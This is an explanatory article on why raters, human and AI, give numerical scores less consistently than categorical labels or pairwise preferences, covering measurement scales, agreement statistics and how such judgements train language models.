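# Numerical ratings and categorical labels: why scores are harder to give consistently, and what this means for training AI models

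## What is asked of a rater who gives a number, a category or a preference?

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, need to know which responses are good, but most questions have no answer key. They therefore collect judgements from raters, who may be paid contractors, doctors or other AI models. A rater reads a response and records an opinion of it. Developers use these records to compare and train models.

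Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe alongside blood-pressure tablets. Answer A says that a few days' use is usually fine, suggests taking it with food, and wrongly adds that ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure. Answer B only advises the user to ask a doctor. The same rater could, without contradiction, give answer A a 5 out of 7, mark it "contains a factual error: yes", and call it better than answer B.

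The 5 is a numerical rating, or score, which is a number given to one item on its own. The "yes" is a categorical label, a choice from a short list of named classes. Preferring A to B is a comparison, a judgement of which of two items is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) formally defines the difference between scores and comparisons. For scores, raters gave each response a whole number from 1 to 7, independently of the others. For comparisons, raters saw a pair of responses and chose "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". A rater needs some idea of what a 5 means to give a score, but needs only the two texts to compare them.

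Many projects collect numbers, categories and preferences together. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 7 and filled in eleven yes/no fields, including "Hallucination" and "Gives harmful advice". They also ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 of them.

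### Why a 4 need not be twice a 2

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, and any other distinct labels could replace them. An ordinal scale records only order, and his example is the hardness scale for minerals. An interval scale, such as a thermometer's, also has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, which is needed for "twice as much" to mean anything. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

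A quality scale from 1 to 7 has no true zero, so a 4 need not be twice as good as a 2. Its steps may not be equal either. Going from 2 to 3 might mean that an answer has become readable, and going from 6 to 7 that it has no flaws left. Unequal steps can change which answer has the higher average. Suppose three raters give one answer 4, 4 and 4, and another answer 2, 3 and 6. The averages are 4 and 3.7. If the steps near the top are larger, so that a 6 should count as a 9, the averages become 4 and 4.7, and the second answer scores higher. The medians (the middle scores) are 4 and 3 in both cases.

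Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly, nobody should average them, though he admitted that doing so often led to fruitful results. Statisticians mostly rejected this rule. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) argued that the right statistic depends on the question, and that averages that break the rule have proved useful in a wide range of cases. That seems right as a guide to practice. But people who average scores, or fit a model to them, are treating the steps between scores as equal, usually without checking that they are.

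### The parts of a score

A simple model accounts for most of the ways in which two people end up with different numbers:

$$\text{score} = \text{spread} \times \text{quality} + \text{offset} + \text{rater-specific view} + \text{occasion noise}$$

Suppose a panel of raters gives an average answer a mean score of 4. An answer's quality is then the number of points by which the panel's mean score for it would be above or below 4. Let answer A have a quality of +1, so that the panel's mean score for it would be 5, and let two raters, Ana and Ben, score it.

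Rater spread is how widely a rater uses the scale for the same range of quality. Ana's spread is 1.5, so she turns the +1 into +1.5. Ben seldom leaves the middle of the scale, so his spread is only 0.5 and he turns the +1 into +0.5. Rater offset is constant leniency or severity. Ana deducts 0.5 from every item, and Ben deducts 0.8. A rater-specific view is a stable disagreement with other raters about particular items. Ana used to work in a pharmacy and judges the mistake about blood pressure harshly, so she deducts another 0.6, and would do so again next month. Ben deducts another 0.2. Occasion noise is whatever changes when the same person judges the same item again. Today it is +0.3 for Ana and −0.3 for Ben.

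Ana arrives at 4.7 and Ben at 3.2. The form accepts only whole numbers, so they write 5 and 3. Ana has given the answer a higher score than Ben even though she thinks less of it than he does, mostly because she uses more of the scale.

Textbook versions of the model are a little simpler. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write a measurement as the sum of an overall mean, a true difference between items, a bias for each rater, an interaction between rater and item, and error. This version has no separate term for how widely each rater spreads their scores, so those differences end up in the interaction, along with rater-specific views. Unless each rater rates the same item at least twice, the interaction can't be separated from the error, so a rater's considered opinion can't be told apart from a momentary lapse.

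Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave these parts other names in their book *Noise*. As Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) summarise them in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, level noise is consistent differences between judges (offset), pattern noise is inconsistency over particular cases, and occasion noise is the part of pattern noise with passing causes such as fatigue. An error that all the judges share is bias, and comparing judges with one another will not reveal it.

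Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings from H1 Connect, a platform on which invited specialists recommend published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. Differences in severity between judges accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and differences between papers accounted for 18%. When the researchers also allowed for judges weighing attributes such as novelty differently, the judges' share rose to 61% and the combined share of papers and journals fell to 7%. The 61% figure needs some caution, because judges attached the attribute tags themselves, so a tag partly reflects the judge's opinion. The model also explained 42% of the variance overall, which is hard to reconcile with shares that add up to 68%. The simpler analysis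 is safer to rely on, and even there judges' severity accounted for more of the variance than differences between papers did.

AI judges (language models prompted to score, label or compare responses) have occasion noise too. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), an Anthropic Opus model graded the same investment banking slide decks twice. The two scores for a deck typically differed by about 4 points (the standard deviation), so two gradings of an unchanged deck could differ by up to 8 points. Scores from the same grading session also seemed to rise or fall together. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from two rounds with few sessions, but if the pattern holds, averaging across items from one session does not remove occasion noise.

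### Categories as cut-offs

Raters base many labels on the same impression of quality they would use to give a score. If the form asks Ana only whether answer A is acceptable, she forms the same four-part impression as before and ticks "yes" if it lies above her cut-off. A scale from 1 to 7 requires six cut-offs instead of one.

In this model, labels contain errors too, mostly near the cut-off. Suppose Ana's cut-off is 4 and her occasion noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An answer she rates 5.5 on average gets a "yes" almost every time. One that averages 4.5 gets a "yes" 84% of the time, and two of her verdicts on different days match only 73% of the time. One that averages exactly 4 gets a "yes" half the time. The same pattern appears in the algebra of *RAR^2* (2026), a training method that takes its rewards from an AI judge's repeated yes/no verdicts on a rubric, a written list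 of criteria. If the judge passes a response with probability *q*, the noise variance of a single verdict is *q*(1 − *q*). That is 0.25 when *q* is 0.5 and less than 0.05 when *q* is 0.95. The total variance of the verdicts is this noise variance, averaged over responses, plus the variance of *q* across responses. With one verdict per response, only the total can be measured, so a mixture of passes and fails does not prove that the judge can tell good responses from bad.

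Severity also affects categorical labels. A rater who takes half a point off every answer gives the same labels as one who sets the cut-off half a point higher. In a comparison, the offset applies to both answers and cancels. Differences in raters' views and occasion noise remain, however, and the choice between two nearly equal answers is again close to random.

Some labels create many more borderline cases than others. Raters will rarely disagree about whether answer A mentions food, but they will disagree more often about whether it contains a factual error, because they have to decide when a simplification becomes a mistake. OpenAI's InstructGPT team first asked its contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful". The team dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the text, and asked instead about narrower matters such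 as sexual or violent content. The cut-off model doesn't apply to classes with no order, such as "cardiology" and "dermatology", because no single line on a quality scale can separate them.

### Agreement and reliability

Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data*, analyse a medical case that fits the cut-off model well. Two experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate during birth as normal, suspicious or pathological. They agreed on 23. In all ten disagreements, the second expert's category was one step more serious than the first's, as we would expect if both experts saw much the same thing but set different cut-offs.

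Percentage agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same answer, here 69.7%. It makes no allowance for luck. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, does:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned the same mix of labels at random. For the heart recordings $P_e$ is 0.326, so kappa is (0.697 − 0.326) / (1 − 0.326), or 0.55. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction can be large. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons; if they would have agreed half the time by guessing, kappa is about 0.45.

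*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews the other measures in use. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Its penalty grows in proportion to either the distance between two ratings (linear) or the square of that distance (quadratic). Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the researcher can choose how to measure the distance between two answers. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between items. If one rater consistently scores higher than another, the absolute-agreement version of the ICC counts that difference as error, while the consistency version ignores it.

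With the categories numbered 1, 2 and 3 wherever a formula needs distances, the 33 recordings give these values:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, categories unordered | 0.55 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.66 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.76 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.77 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
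| ICC, consistency | 0.83 |

The 66 judgements are the same in the top and bottom rows. Comparing a kappa for labels with an ICC for scores therefore means comparing two formulas as well as two formats, so an apparent difference in consistency between the formats may come from the formulas.

Reliability is a separate idea from agreement, although people use the words interchangeably. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. *We need to talk about reliability* gives the standard formula:

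$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the errors. Raters whose error variance is 0.5 have a reliability of 0.80 on a mix of good and terrible answers with a true variance of 2. Equally careful raters, with the same error variance, have a reliability of only 0.33 on uniformly decent answers with a true variance of 0.25. The H1 Connect figures may be lower for the same reason, since specialists there choose which papers to recommend and poor ones seldom appear.

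Raters can score high on any of these measures and still be wrong. If they all overrate confident prose, for example, they will agree with one another fairly well. James makes the same distinction between reliability and validity, where validity means that the ratings capture what they are meant to capture.

### How a judgement becomes a training signal

Developers use judgements to train models in several ways. The InstructGPT team used comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. They adjusted it until the difference between two rewards matched the log odds that a labeller would prefer one response to the other. Then they used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the policy, the model they wanted to improve, to give responses with higher rewards. Scores can train a reward model too. Bansal and colleagues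 rescaled the 1-to-7 ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a model to them by squared error, which assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. Other developers do without a reward model and have an AI judge score or label each response during training, as in *RAR^2*. The simplest method is to keep the responses that score above some threshold and fine-tune the policy on them, which means training it further to imitate them. With a threshold of 5, answer A, with its blood-pressure mistake, enters the training data if Ana rated it but not if Ben did.

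## Do raters really agree less on numbers than on categories?

Raters match less often when they have more answers to choose from, even if their opinions are equally close. This could help explain why two raters often tick the same label but seldom write the same number, which is the usual reason for thinking that labels are more consistent.

### Why identical answers are a poor test

Suppose Ana and Ben each form a private impression of every answer they read. Their impressions follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.80. (A correlation is 1 when one rater's numbers rise in exact step with the other's, and 0 when the two are unrelated.) First they say only whether each answer belongs in the better or the worse half. The share of answers on which their labels match is

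$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.8)}{\pi} \approx 0.795$$

They would match on 50% by guessing, so kappa is 0.59.

Next they report the same impressions as whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Before rounding, the gap between their scores for an answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.95 points. Even this small gap often leads them to different whole numbers, and they write the same number for only 39% of answers. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 15, the gap is ten times as wide in points, and they match on 4%.

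| How Ana and Ben answer | Identical answers | Kappa | Weighted kappa, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better or worse half | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 7-point scale | 39% | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 100-point scale | 4% | 0.02 | 0.80 |

(The calculation leaves out the few scores that would fall off the ends of a scale.)

Ana and Ben hold the same opinions in every row. The 100-point scale looks useless if we count identical scores or use ordinary kappa, but it does best on weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, because a score also records how far above or below the middle an answer lies. On the 7-point scale, almost nine in ten pairs of scores are equal or one point apart.

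But correlation can overstate agreement. If Ana starts giving every answer one point more on the 7-point scale, her correlation with Ben stays at 0.80, while the ICC for absolute agreement falls to 0.65. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the output of eight systems, and their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The correlation between each pair of annotators was 0.17 or 0.18, which the researchers first reported as "low but positive agreement". They then recalculated agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which counts differences in leniency as disagreement, and got 0.014, about what guessing would give.

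Percent agreement on labels can mislead too, when one class is rare. If Ana and Ben each fail only the worst tenth of answers, their labels match on 91% of them. But 82% would match by chance, so kappa is only 0.51, lower than when they each fail the worst half.

A fair comparison therefore needs the same items, similar raters and one agreement formula that suits both formats. Before measuring agreement, researchers can group the scores into the same classes as the labels, or turn both scores and comparisons into an order of preference. They can also check both formats against an outside standard, such as experts' verdicts.

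### Scores and preferences from the same raters

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports a trial that meets most of these conditions. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset. They scored each response on its own from 1 to 5. At a different time, and with the items in a new order, the same people compared the responses in pairs. They said which response they preferred, if either, and whether it was a little or much better. Two annotators judged each pair in both formats.

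The second format is a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better", so both formats have five possible answers. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the graded preferences. Two annotators gave a response the same score only 35.7% of the time, and differed by one point another 36.3% of the time.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also worked out which response each annotator's separate scores favoured, counting equal scores as no preference. This allows a direct comparison:

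| Agreement between two annotators | Preference implied by scores | Preference stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 54% | 59% |
| Same verdict, or at least one had no preference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Annotators gave identical verdicts more often when they stated preferences directly, but they also contradicted each other more often, with one choosing A and the other B. The differences were small, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preferences were better data than scores.

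But the two formats often led to different judgments. An annotator's stated preference matched the preference implied by their own scores only 60% of the time, hardly more often than it matched another annotator's stated preference. Outright contradictions were less common within one annotator (12%) than between two (19%). Bansal and colleagues also found ratings that contradicted rankings.

Annotators also tended to disagree on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two annotators' answers were at least three steps apart. The overlap between the two formats' lists of ambiguous items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical lists, and the sizes of the disagreements correlated at only 0.2. They concluded that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item, but that may be too strong. With two annotators per item, one careless answer can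 make an item ambiguous, so even two rounds of the same format would produce different lists. Nobody ran a second round of either format, so we don't know how much overlap to expect.

The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage varied interpretations. If one annotator cared most about safety and another about helpfulness, they would disagree in either format. The trial is therefore good evidence that collecting preferences doesn't remove the disagreement caused by a vague question, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a precise one.

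### Picking the best and the worst

Relative judgements did better in a larger trial with a simpler question. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowd workers how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one version, workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, called best-worst scaling, they saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. Those two picks determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two terms. A term's score is the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. The researchers collected the same total number of answers for each method, 20 for every term on the list.

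Ordinary agreement figures don't suit best-worst scaling. Mohammad and Kiritchenko explain in *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation* that workers who see two nearly equal terms should be divided over which to pick, because their split votes give the terms similar scores. Kappa would count this useful information as error. They instead measured split-half reliability by randomly dividing the answers into two halves, calculating every term's score from each half, and correlating the two sets of scores.

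Best-worst scaling reached a split-half reliability of 0.98 and the rating scale 0.95. To reach 0.95, best-worst scaling needed three answers per term and ratings needed ten. The gap was much wider for terms that are hard to place. For 83 positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Those phrases are close together in meaning, which lowers reliability for any method, but both methods were used on the same phrases.

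Kiritchenko and Mohammad also showed workers 180 terms a second time, a few minutes to a few days later. Workers changed 37% of their ratings, by an average of 1.27 points, and changed more of them after longer gaps. This is clear evidence of occasion noise in scores, but the researchers did not test whether workers would also repeat their best-worst picks.

Some kinds of answers can also take longer to give than others. In *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), four trained linguists looked for subtle bias in messages of praise between co-workers. They took about 25 seconds to categorize a sentence and 60 seconds to judge a set of four. If rating a word and judging four words took time in the same proportion, three best-worst answers would take as long as about seven ratings, a modest saving over ten.

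Glenn and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.32 for the categories and a split-half reliability of 0.84 for best-worst scaling. These figures cannot be compared directly, because the first describes individual linguists' labels and the second describes scores pooled from many answers. When the researchers pooled the labels too, by taking the share of linguists who marked a sentence as biased in any way, the result correlated at 0.72 with the best-worst scores. So the pooled labels contained much of the same information about how strong the bias was, and the linguists produced them in less than a quarter of the time that best-worst scaling took.

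*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, also found that comparisons had only a modest advantage once both formats were converted to rankings. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items in pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated items from 1 to 5. The ratings themselves still looked very inconsistent, with annotators' average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, while another did so in 81%. Most of this inconsistency is in offset (how high an annotator scores overall) and spread (how widely their scores vary), which affect the numbers much more than the order of the items.

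### Seeing two texts side by side

In comparison formats, raters both see a second text and give a preference instead of a score. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) separated these two changes in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*.

Professional translators checked machine translations in three ways. In the standard method, they saw one translation at a time, marked each error, and gave it a category and a severity, from which the researchers calculated a score. In the second, they did the same with two translations of the same text side by side. In the third, they saw both translations and said only which was better and by how much. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways. To compare the methods, Song and colleagues reduced every result to one of three verdicts (first better, second better or equal) and calculated Krippendorff's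 alpha on those.

| Krippendorff's alpha | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Marking errors side by side produced the only large gain in consistency, while choosing without marking errors (the last column) barely improved on the standard method. This suggests that preferences are not inherently more consistent than scores. Marking side by side probably helped because translators treated the two texts more evenly. When both translations contained the same error, translators working on one text at a time marked the same words in both only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. Side by side, those figures rose to 68% and 79%. However, choosing took about 60% less time than the standard method, while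 marking errors side by side took about 20% more.

Agreement was low throughout partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality. Agreement on comparisons depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. Suppose Ana and Ben's judgements are as noisy when they compare answers as when they score them on the 7-point scale. They would pick the same answer 97% of the time if the two answers were really two points apart, but only 58% of the time if they were half a point apart. On pairs drawn at random, they would agree 80% of the time, the same as when they sorted single answers into better and worse halves.

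In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants saw two images with captions and said which caption fitted its image better. They agreed on 95% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.85. The researchers noted that the two items in many pairs differed greatly in quality, which helps to explain the high agreement. A developer who compares two versions of the same chatbot will mostly have pairs of similar quality, and so should not expect agreement this high.

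### From two levels to a hundred

Several teams have tested whether more points make raters less consistent by using different scales on the same items. Most did not find that agreement fell steadily as the scale got finer.

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, had crowd workers judge the truth of 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Some workers used three named levels, some used six, and some used a slider from 0 to 100, with ten workers judging each statement on each scale. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.07 and 0.13 on all three scales. The researchers then grouped the finer scales into fewer levels in many different ways, and alpha stayed between 0 and 0.15. The workers disagreed about which statements were true, and having fewer levels did not help them agree.

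The slider had drawbacks that didn't show up in alpha. With the slider, 22% of workers failed the quality checks, compared with 12% on the three-level scale. These checks included rating an obviously false statement below an obviously true one. Also, 35% of slider answers were multiples of ten, so many workers were in effect using a scale of about eleven points.

In a similar trial on search results, crowd workers agreed with each other more when they used finer scales. *On the effect of relevance scales in crowdsourcing relevance assessments* (Roitero, Maddalena and Mizzaro, 2021) compared judgements of how relevant a document was to a search, made on scales with two, four and a hundred levels and by magnitude estimation. In magnitude estimation, raters may write any positive number, and a number twice as large means twice the relevance. The workers' judgements matched experts' about equally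 well on all four scales. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) favours the bounded hundred-level scale over unbounded magnitude estimation, because judgements on a hundred levels were closer to those on two and four levels than magnitude estimates were.

Freedom to choose any number seems to make individual answers less consistent. In *The Magnitude of Truth*, Soprano, Tapu and colleagues (2025) collected magnitude estimates of the truth of 120 political statements and compared them with judgements from an earlier study that used six named levels, from "Pants On Fire" to "True". Alpha among workers was 0.29 for the named levels and 0.15 for the free numbers. Some of that difference may come from the formula or from how the researchers converted the free numbers to a common range, and they caution that alphas for different types of scale are hard to compare. Comparing workers' answers with those of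 professional fact-checkers avoids part of this problem. Individual workers matched the fact-checkers' level 29% of the time with named levels and 24% with free numbers. But free numbers were slightly better at identifying which of two statements was truer, at 58% against 56%. When the researchers combined ten workers' answers, the two scales were about equally accurate.

Combining answers can hide differences between scales, so it matters whether a figure describes one rater or a panel. For *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected ten ratings for each of 100 product reviews on several scales, asking how positive or negative the reviewer felt. The ICC for a single rating was 0.74 on both a scale with seven named points and a slider from 0 to 100, but 0.64 when raters clicked on a blank line with no slider. For the average of ten ratings, the ICCs were 0.96, 0.96 and 0.94, so the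 blank line looked nearly as good as the other two.

Replacing the seven-point scale with a slider made no difference in that trial, but changing the question lowered agreement. When Han and colleagues asked separately how negative and how positive a review was, the ICC for a single rating fell to 0.60 with named points and 0.65 with the slider. Raters now had to decide whether a lukewarm review contained praise, criticism or both before choosing a number.

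Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the same 12 people score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The group's average scores were highly reliable on all three scales, although the choice of scale did affect how closely AI judges' scores matched the people's. The study tests the effect of finer scales less than it seems to, because the raters could use decimals, and a score of 3.7 out of 5 is as precise as 74 out of 100.

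### Agreement on order without agreement on category

Raters can also look less consistent when they use categories. To assess retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, doctors look for abnormally wide and twisted blood vessels in the retina, known as plus disease, and classify each eye as normal, pre-plus or plus. *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) had six specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, classify 34 images and also compare images in pairs and say which was more severe. The average weighted kappa between two specialists was 0.27 for the diagnosis, and as low as 0.06 for one pair, while their average correlation on the order of severity was 0.84.

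This again compares a kappa with a correlation, which explains some of the gap. By the arcsine formula, two raters whose impressions correlate at 0.84 would have a kappa of about 0.63 if both split the images at the median. Unlike the diagnosis, the ranking also combines many comparisons of each image, which evens out momentary lapses. But these two differences can't fully explain a kappa as low as 0.27.

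In a companion paper under the same main title, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016) ordered images by severity and looked at where each of eight experts changed from one diagnosis to the next. Each expert kept to their own cut-offs fairly consistently, but some needed to see much more abnormality than others before they would call an eye "plus".

Ana and Ben's impressions still correlate at 0.80, but now Ben is stricter. Ana passes the better half of answers, and Ben sets his cut-off one standard deviation higher. Their labels match on 65% of answers instead of 80%, and kappa falls from 0.59 to 0.30. If they had given scores instead, Ben's severity would have shown up as a lower average, and someone could have adjusted for it.

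Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues also recovered much of the order of the images by combining the specialists' labels. They treated the diagnoses as numbers and averaged the six for each image, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from comparisons. An image near most specialists' cut-offs gets a mixture of diagnoses, so its average falls between them.

Agreement on this diagnosis is sometimes better. In *Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022), 34 members of the committee responsible for the disease's international classification labelled 30 photographs for plus disease. The average weighted kappa was 0.67 and the average correlation was 0.88. People who have worked on the same definitions may well use similar cutoffs between categories. But the photographs were also different, and that alone can change the result a great deal. In Campbell and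 colleagues' study, the experts matched a reference diagnosis on 80% to 94% of images in one set and 29% to 79% in another.

None of these trials shows that using numbers in itself makes raters less consistent. Raters repeat exact scores less often than exact labels, and they differ in how they use a scale, but they often agree about as well on which items are better. Comparisons have an advantage in some tasks, especially when items are close together or hard to place, and categories have one when all raters share the same boundaries. Otherwise, the size and even the direction of the gap depend on the agreement coefficient used, the number of points on the scale, and how well raters understood what separated one point or class from the next.

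## Why is a number harder to give consistently?

A rater who has formed an opinion of an answer still has to turn that opinion into a number. Several things can go wrong in that step, and most of them can also go wrong when the rater picks a category.

### Naming a level from memory

Most people can hear that two tones differ in pitch, but they soon make mistakes when they hear tones one at a time and have to identify each by number. The psychologist George Miller drew attention to this gap in 1956, and *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews the experiments on it. Typically, a researcher numbers a set of tones from lowest to highest, plays them in random order and asks listeners for each tone's number. Listeners make no mistakes with two or three tones, a few with four, and many with five or more.

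Researchers measure performance in bits. Choosing correctly between two equally likely options takes 1 bit, between four takes 2 bits, and between eight takes 3. The information that a listener transmits is

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{tone})$$

Here $H(\text{answer})$ measures how unpredictable the listener's answers are overall, and $H(\text{answer} \mid \text{tone})$ measures how unpredictable they are to someone who knows which tone is playing. With eight equally common tones, a perfect listener transmits 3 bits. Another listener might always know which pair a tone belongs to (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) but have to guess within the pair. That listener transmits 3 − 1 = 2 bits, as much as someone who can name four tones perfectly.

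As the set of tones grows, the information transmitted stops rising. The same happens with other sensations. These are typical limits from Stewart and colleagues' list, though experiments on the same sensation sometimes differ:

| What people judged | Limit in bits | Levels named without error |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | about 3 |
| Saltiness | 1.7 | about 3 |
| Loudness | 2.2 | about 5 |
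| Pitch | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 | about 5 |
| Position between two marks | 3.2 | about 9 |

To name a tone, a listener has to remember where it belongs among all the others, whereas comparing two tones only requires noticing a difference. Poor hearing does not explain the limit, because spacing the tones more widely hardly helps once listeners can tell neighbouring tones apart. People can also distinguish two neighbouring items almost perfectly when there are no others, but confuse the same two when they belong to a larger set.

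This limit applies to ordered categories as much as to numbers, because the numbers in these experiments are only names for positions. Renaming seven levels from "terrible" to "excellent" would not make them easier to recognise. Short lists of labels do have an advantage, because a choice between two classes needs only 1 bit, while seven equally common levels need 2.8 bits, slightly more than the limit for pitch. But adding more points does not necessarily make judgments worse. When Hake and Garner asked people to judge the position of a pointer, they transmitted about as much information when they could use any number from 0 to 100 as when they chose from a list of only the positions in use. This fits the trials in which finer scales reduced agreement only slightly.

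The limit probably explains only a small part of the inconsistency in ratings of text. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, scores with a reliability of $\rho$ transmit

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

bits about quality. A single rating of a product review in Han and colleagues' trial had an ICC of 0.74, which works out at about 1 bit. A rater who reached the limit for pitch, 2.3 bits, would have a reliability of 0.96. Raters of text fall so far short of this that something else must be causing most of their errors.

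### Judging each item against the last one

Stewart and colleagues proposed that people have no lasting memory of the levels. In their relative judgement model, listeners start from the correct answer for the previous tone, which the experimenter usually reveals after each attempt. They estimate how far the new tone is above or below the previous one and adjust the answer by that amount. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one seems three steps higher, they answer 7.

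Listeners make errors because they are imprecise when they convert a difference into a number, especially when many answers are possible, and because they partly confuse the latest difference with earlier ones. Suppose the tones are 8, 1 and 6, so the pitch falls seven steps and then rises five. If a tenth of the fall blends into the rise, the rise seems to be only 4.3 steps, and the listener answers 5 instead of 6. The answer has shifted towards the previous tone, 1, and away from the one before it, 8. Experimenters regularly find both shifts. Stewart and colleagues knew of no experiment of this kind without strong effects of order.

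A person rating chatbot answers usually gets no feedback and would have to start from their own previous score. Any error in that score could carry over into the next one.

Researchers dispute whether people make these judgements by comparing each item with the previous one. In *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), critics objected that the model predicts people's choices but not how long they take to make them, and that people are especially accurate after the largest jumps, where the model seemed to predict more errors. Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, confirmed this pattern in three more sets of data. The original model reproduced the pattern when he fitted it to each person's individual answers, but underestimated it. The fit improved when he assumed that people sometimes compare a tone with the one two places back. He acknowledged that if people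 could use any earlier tone, the model would in effect become a theory of long-term memory.

Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested the supposed first step directly by asking people how far each item was from the one before. People did this badly, and their accuracy varied with the size of the jump differently than it did when they named items. Guest and colleagues concluded that people more likely compare each item with remembered examples. This is good evidence against the model as a full explanation, but not against the influence of previous items, which many experiments have found.

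Previous items affect how people categorize the current one too, mainly when it is near the boundary between categories. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2002) asked ten students to sort ten tones into two classes, the five lowest and the five highest. Students classified tone 5, just below the boundary, more accurately after tone 10 than after tone 1, and tone 6, just above it, more accurately after tone 1 than after tone 10. The effect was about half as large in a second experiment, in which people sorted simple drawings.

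People may partly rely on a shortcut, repeating the last label if the new item is similar to the previous one and switching if it is very different. A listener using only this shortcut could classify 85% of a random sequence correctly, but would get tone 5 right only about 4% of the time when it followed tone 1, because the large jump suggests a change of class. The students did much better than that, so they probably also remembered something about the pitch itself. Numerical answers shift towards the previous item, while labels for borderline items shift away from it, and the researchers could not explain why.

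There is less evidence on order effects with text. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones as less subjective. This is only one person's impression. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so such shifts would look like disagreement about the texts. Showing everyone the same order could raise agreement without improving the scores, since everyone's scores would shift in the same direction.

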